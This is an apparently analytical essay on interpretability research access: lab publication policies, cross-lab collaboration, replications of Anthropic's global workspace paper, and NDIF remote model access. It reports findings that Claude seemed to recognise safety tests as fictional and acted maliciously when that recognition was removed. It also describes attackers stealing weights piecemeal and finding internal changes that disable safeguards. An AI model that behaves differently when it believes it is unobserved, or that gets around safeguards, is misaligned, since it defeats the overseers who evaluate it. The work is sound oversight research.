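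Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with stricter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. They may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because the first ratio dates from about two years before the Financial Times reported the embargo. Much of the decline could have come before the new rules.

The ratio can also fall even if departures don't increase. Suppose a company loses 50 researchers a year. If it hires 600 one year, the ratio is 12 to 1. If it hires only 100 in a later year, the ratio is 2 to 1. Fast growth raises the ratio, which helps explain why Anthropic's was 22 to 1 in 2025. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for DeepMind.

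Current and former employees gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures. Meta and Microsoft were offering large amounts of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race, and morale was falling. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google. That change could make a scientist leave even if she were free to publish everything. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported three missed release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and an employee revolt over defence work.

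Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of openness either. Meta gave away its Llama models, yet its ratio in 2025 was only 3 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Each of these companies offered them other things besides a different publication policy.

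The embargo applied to generative AI, so it might have driven away specialists in language models more than other researchers. Zeki reports a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that also handle images or sound, because specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind could still have ended up with more of these specialists. If two people joined for each one who left, it gained about 31 of them for every 19 it lost. Those who left may also have done so because rivals are most eager to hire people with their skills.

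Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies using public information, which may miss some staff, and its published figures don't separate out interpretability researchers. A better test would compare DeepMind researchers whose papers the embargo delayed with colleagues in the same field who could publish at once. It would need records on both groups from before and after the rules changed, which Google probably has but outsiders don't.

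### When rivals work together

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint study by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. According to Lin, the study was one result of Anthropic spending a lot of time helping other groups implement circuit tracing. Four teams split the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder, which Lin thought would have taken one team longer.

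An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer of a model. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature from one layer contribute directly to all the later ones, which makes circuits easier to follow but takes much more memory. The teams trained both types on GPT-2 and measured how much of the model's computation each could account for on 260 prompts. The cross-layer type generally did better, but not dramatically, so a group that lacks the memory for it can reasonably use ordinary transcoders.

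The study also included practical knowledge that papers often omit. Researchers usually shuffle activations from different texts before training a transcoder. Storing a billion tokens' worth of activations from every layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters takes more than 130 terabytes. The teams found that they could skip the shuffling with little effect on the final result, although training became less stable.

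They also timed several programs for one of the main calculations. The slowest took 8.35 seconds, while programs released by OpenAI and Meta took 0.84 seconds. Neither company took part in the study, but its readers could save computing time by using the companies' code. DeepMind's researchers explained how they had adapted OpenAI's approach to JAX, the software Google uses to train models.

Ideas and tools have also moved between competitors without joint projects. Anthropic's fellows built their circuit-tracing library around transcoders that Google had trained for Gemma 2, and Google later adopted Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders for Gemma Scope 2. Goodfire based the design of its Llama autoencoders on one of Anthropic's monthly updates. Alibaba's Qwen team used a training technique from OpenAI's 2024 paper to keep features from going unused. The website Neuronpedia hosts tools from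 Google DeepMind, Anthropic's fellows and OpenAI.

This exchange could make sense even for companies that care only about profit. Suppose the three developers from the example take turns paying for a project and publishing the result. Over three rounds, each loses $1 million when it pays and gains $4 million each time a rival does, for a net gain of $7 million. If they raced in secret every time, each would lose $3 million.

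A developer could cheat by keeping its result secret when its turn came. It would then earn $3 million instead of losing $1 million, a gain of $4 million. But if its rivals responded by returning to the secret race, then in each of the next two rounds it would lose $1 million instead of gaining $4 million, which would cost it $10 million in total.

Sharing would break down if a developer expected one discovery to put it permanently ahead, since it would no longer need its rivals' future results. It would also break down if developers could hide discoveries without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that companies reason this way. Personal ties may matter more, since McGrath started DeepMind's interpretability team before he co-founded Goodfire. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, so the two aren't full rivals.

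The companies also limited the joint study to small open-weight models, so no participant had to show a competitor how its commercial model works. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their findings in these models were often less "exciting" than what Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Research that outsiders can't count

Counting a company's papers can't show how much it withholds. A company with 20 interpretability papers might have withheld 2 other results, or 200. Some work also goes unpublished for reasons other than secrecy. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the interpretability team shares minor findings because it is unlikely to write papers about them. Other teams probably have similar findings that they haven't taken the time to write up.

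Former staff have revealed the most so far about what companies withhold. But they may have grievances against their former employers, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from describing the research itself. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times explained DeepMind's new rules but did not establish how many papers the company delayed or stopped.

Patents could add some evidence, since applicants have to explain how their invention works and patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. A search might find interpretability methods that never appeared in a paper, though it would miss the newest ones and any kept as trade secrets. Companies have a good reason to keep training methods secret, because they could hardly tell whether a rival had copied a patented one internally.

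Outsiders can also learn that a tool exists, even if no paper explains it, when a company reports results from it in a system card, the document describing the company's tests of a new model. Independent researchers could keep a list of such tools and check each year which ones the companies had published. The list would miss any tools that companies left out of their system cards.

The time between a method's first use and its publication may be the most informative measure of how competition affects publication. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model in February 2026 and announced the tool in May, so it had the tool for about three months or more before outsiders did. This delay alone is weak evidence of withholding, because some of that time must have gone into experiments and writing. But if a company usually published methods within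 three months and took a year for those that improved its products, competition would be a likely explanation.

Companies could allow this comparison by stating in each paper when they first used the method. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could collect these dates for unpublished methods.

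## Can outsiders do the work without the companies' models?

Even with funding and a published method, outsiders need a model to study, and most of the systems that worry safety researchers are closed. Outsiders can do the work without closed models only if what they learn from open-weight models also applies to closed ones.

Many outside researchers don't study the best open models either. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open-weight model used in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although much better open models had become available. The figure is two years old, but its causes, expensive chips and difficult engineering, remain.

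### The global workspace paper

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) in July 2026. Outsiders tried to repeat the work on open-weight models within weeks, which makes it a good test of how far findings carry over. The paper draws on global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something with a similar function, but they take no position on whether it involves subjective experience.

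Their evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, for which Anthropic also released code. Let h be the activation for one word at some middle layer. A small change to h shifts the model's final activations for that word and all later ones, and the Jacobian is the table of these effects. The team averages it over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

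word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn a final activation into a score for every word, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are the ones that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context.

Each word also gets a direction in activation space, so researchers can swap one concept for another. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the paper, describes several such experiments. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 legs instead of 8. The team also swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish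 when asked. *J-Space* (2026) suggests that the model uses separate representations for reasoning about the language and writing in it.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda for a public review and sent him an early draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he divides Anthropic's paper into four claims. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", and that the lens reads this space better than an older method that leaves out J. He was only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, because he expects it to miss things and raise false alarms. He had no strong opinion on whether the space resembles the workspace in a brain.

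Anthropic chose Nanda as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. But he works for a competitor, and he published the experiments that failed along with those that worked.

### What carried over to open models

Nanda and two junior researchers tested the findings on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. *JLence* is a smaller attempt by one person who used a laptop to study four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A dash in the table means the replication didn't report the experiment.

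| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B | Models up to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a hidden step changes the answer | Yes | Weakly, and swapping the answer itself worked better | Hidden step visible, but no swap reported |
| The model reports the swapped concept as its own choice | Yes | Weak but positive effect | – |
| The model can hold a concept "in mind" while copying unrelated text | Yes | Moderate success | – |
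| A planned rhyme appears early and shapes the line | Yes | No | – |
| The steps of a sum appear in order | Yes | No | – |
| Swapping France for China changes several facts | In 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength | – | Yes, but in the largest model Germany's capital also became Beijing |
| Interventions affect reasoning but spare routine writing | Mostly | – | No |

The first row shows why a partial replication is hard to interpret. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could compute "France" as a hidden step and then "Paris". Or its directions for France and Paris could be so closely related that swapping the country directly changes the answer, without the hidden step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, which counts against the second explanation, but in Qwen, swapping the capital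 worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to reveal a hidden step.

The failures with rhymes and sums are also ambiguous. Nanda thinks they could come from mistakes in his group's experiments or from Qwen's weaker abilities. Neuronpedia had similar trouble with an NLA that Andy Xu trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The NLA handled simple concepts surprisingly well, but Neuronpedia couldn't get it to show planned rhymes. If a small model doesn't plan its rhymes, researchers can't use it to study how a large one does.

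*JLence* counts five of six findings as reproduced, which is generous because one of the five is a check that the code works and another consists of anecdotes. The sixth finding, which it does not count as reproduced, most resembles a workspace. Removing the lens's directions from Gemma-2-9b lowered its multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Swapping Spanish for French also made the model continue the passage in French. The small size of these models may explain the difference from Claude, but *JLence* also used a simpler method than Anthropic's to remove the directions.

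People also disagree about whether open models have the three bands of layers that Anthropic describes, with the workspace in the middle. *JLence* found all three, while Nanda saw four or five less distinct bands in Qwen. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a critic named Hoel ran Anthropic's code on open-weight models and found no clear division. The post *small models have a global workspace* claims that the result depends on whether the model was trained with modern methods, not on its size. This disagreement suggests that findings may not carry over reliably even from one open model to another.

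The method has transferred to other models much better than the findings have. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens works significantly better if it uses only the 10 to 20% of text positions with the strongest effects. Nanda's group found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. Phrases such as "what does this mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences. When the researchers suppressed them, Qwen was more likely to take a pun about boiled eggs literally. Anthropic can look for something similar in Claude.

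Outsiders can test the practical claim too. A commenter on Nanda's review used a ready-made lens to detect when a Qwen model was secretly following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a program that only counts words scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens may do better on Claude, but outsiders can't test that.

### What only Anthropic can check

The paper's most important safety results concern Claude itself. In one test of harmful behaviour, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that Claude recognised the scenario as artificial. When the team removed these representations, Claude sometimes behaved maliciously. Nanda offers a more mundane explanation, which is that removing the representations may stop Claude from writing that the scenario is fake, and what it writes affects what it does next. Someone would have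 to repeat the experiment on Claude to find out which explanation is right.

Anthropic also compared a Claude model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In another experiment, it trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions. Outsiders can try the same training on an open model. Success would make Anthropic's result more believable, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic measured Claude correctly.

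Sometimes a company will run an experiment for an outsider. Anthropic's team provided extra tests of the relationship between France and Paris, which Nanda found convincing. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who study global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they recall that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions. These exchanges improved the paper without giving anyone access to Claude. But the reviewers had to trust the numbers they received, and researchers whom Anthropic hasn't invited may not get an answer.

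### Reasoning models since DeepSeek R1

In March 2025, Bau and colleagues complained that researchers were studying China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI's reasoning models were closed. They counted Meta as the only major American developer that released large models openly.

American open-weight models are now easier to find. According to Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview*, which lists the models scientists can use on a research cloud, the service added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Meta's Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Google's Gemma 4 in October 2026. It removed R1 in May 2026. The list doesn't show which models interpretability researchers choose to study.

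Replications of the workspace paper suggest that researchers choose both Chinese and American models. *JLence* used models from Alibaba and Google, while Nanda chose Alibaba's over his own employer's. Researchers no longer have to study a Chinese model for lack of an open American one. But OpenAI didn't open up the models it sells when it released gpt-oss, so that part of the complaint still stands.

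### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

Bau's own answer to the problem is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers experiment on a model without having a copy of it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain the process with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researcher writes Python code with a free library called NNsight. The code sets three neurons in one layer to a high value while the model reads "The truth is the".
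2. NNsight doesn't run this code. It converts the code into a graph, a description of which values to read or change and at what point, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the graph alongside a copy of the model that is already on its chips. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine receives the whole graph but holds only some of the parameters.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. Here, that is the model's output, which changes from a word like "truth" to one like "lie".

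The changes a researcher makes to a model on NDIF last only for a single run, so many researchers can share one copy. Sharing also saves them the time it takes to load a large model. In tests, NDIF was faster than a researcher's own share of a supercomputer for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

NDIF is free. It serves several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, according to its *Get Started*, and its home page also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The largest model listed there has 405 billion parameters. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of the publicly funded chips need an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run the software on their own machines. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same design.

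All of these models are open-weight, and NDIF's public pages name no closed-model developer as a participant. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that companies could adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. In 2021, Anthropic described Garçon, its own internal system for inspecting models remotely. Garçon gives each user a separate copy of the model, so Anthropic couldn't simply open it to the public. But because Anthropic was able to build it, technical difficulty is probably not the main reason companies stay out of NDIF.

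### What a closed model could leak

NDIF's main protection for a closed model would be to keep its parameters on the host's machines. A dishonest user could still try to download them piece by piece, disguised as results. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes limiting downloads so strictly that copying a model would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years.

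A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If every user can download 1 gigabyte a day, one thief would need 2,000 days to copy it, but 100 thieves working together would need only 20. The host would therefore have to limit total downloads as well as each user's, and watch for users who save suspicious values.

The same limit affects honest researchers. An activation of 8,000 two-byte numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so a gigabyte holds about 62,000 of them. That is plenty to check a particular claim but far too few to train a sparse autoencoder on a large model. Bau and colleagues accept that researchers would have to do such work inside the secure system, so somebody has to provide chips for it there.

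Download limits don't protect everything a company may want to hide. A researcher needs an outline of the model's structure, such as its number of layers, to write a request, and companies often keep this secret. A competitor could use small amounts of data to learn how the model solves a problem. Attackers could look for internal changes that switch off its safeguards and then search for prompts with the same effect. The host could vet its users, but then NDIF for closed models would be closer to the trusted circle Soares proposed than to open publication.

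The choice of host also matters. If Anthropic ran the service, it could see what its critics were testing before they published. A university or government could run it instead, but Anthropic would then have to hand over Claude's parameters. Bau imagines a network with both kinds of host, including neutral ones that don't compete with anybody.

### Who may publish what

Outsiders can get access in several other ways. Each one also affects who decides what the public learns.

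| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the company gives up | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Run any experiment, including retraining | Control of the model | The researchers |
| NDIF or a similar service | Read and change activations | Some secrets about how the model works | The researchers, unless a closed-model host sets conditions |
| Experiments by company staff | Ask questions and comment on the answers | Staff time | The reviewers control their comments, and the company controls the data |
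| Contracted audit | Whatever the contract allows | Confidential information, within agreed limits | The parties to the contract |
| Evaluators inside the company | Potentially, most of what an employee can do | Broad confidential knowledge | The evaluators and the company, under the terms they agree |

Downloadable weights give researchers the most freedom, but a company can't take them back. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image model that people have used to make child sexual abuse material. Its developer had no practical way to stop them once copies had spread.

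An auditor such as Transluce could run Nanda's test on Claude under contract, without making the model public. But if the company pays for the audit, it can choose a less demanding auditor next time, and it may refuse to sign a contract that lets the auditor publish unfavourable results. Public funding would reduce the first problem, but solving the second requires a contract that gives the auditor the right to publish.

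In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators with access like an employee's could examine the training data as well as the activations, which neither NDIF nor downloadable weights allow, so they could have checked Anthropic's whole account of Claude's Russian answers. But employees normally need permission to publish, and if evaluators did too, they could tell the public only what the company allowed. They should at least be free to report whether a published claim held up when they repeated the experiment. Before they publish, the company should have a short period to ask them to remove details that would help attackers.

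A few evaluators also can't replace a large research community. An embedded team has limited time and may never think of the tests that Dingeto and Denamganaï ran on the NLA. It would help if outsiders could send the team code to run, as they do with NDIF. The team would check the results for anything dangerous before returning them.

### The cost of studying the largest models

Money matters most when a model is both open and very large. Bau estimates that most academics can't work with models above about 100 billion parameters, because researchers have to split each model across many chips and get their experiments to run on all of them.

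Some methods are still cheap at this size. Computing the Jacobian lens takes roughly one backward pass for every number in an activation, repeated for each sample text. A backward pass is a calculation that traces effects from the output back through the model. Anthropic used a thousand texts but found that ten work almost as well. Nanda's group used only four for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or about $24 if each chip costs $3 an hour to rent. However, the group didn't check the result very carefully.

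An NLA costs far more. The reinforcement learning stage took 576 chip-hours for Gemma-3-27B. If that grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 21,000 chip-hours, or $64,000 at the same price per chip-hour. Many very large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which would lower the cost, but failed runs would raise it.

Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. If each contained 7,000 two-byte numbers, they would fill 42 terabytes, which would take a remote user 115 years to download at a gigabyte a day. Goodfire also needed engineering work that a shared service could do once for everybody, which might save more money than cheaper chips would.

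### Running the same study on open and closed models

Running the same study on open and closed models of similar ability is the best way to learn how far findings carry over. Researchers would fix the code and questions in advance and use only questions that every model can answer without writing out its reasoning, which would avoid the difficulty Nanda had with Qwen. Outsiders could run the open half, while the company's staff or embedded evaluators would run the closed half and publish every result.

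Researchers could try the swap of France for China, which worked on Claude in 76 of 192 trials (40%), on three open models of similar ability. If the swap worked in 38%, 41% and 44% of trials, outsiders could study this effect reasonably well without Claude, but not if it worked in only around 10% on all three. If the rates were 10%, 40% and 70%, the effect would vary so much between models that researchers could learn little about Claude even with access to Gemini, and they would need access to each model they cared about. With 192 trials per model, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

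The study should include several kinds of finding, because some may apply to other models better than others. Findings about how models represent languages might be similar across models, while whether a model recognises an evaluation could depend on how its developer trained it. Nanda wants to use the lens on Gemini, so Google could add a second closed model to the comparison if it is willing to publish the results.
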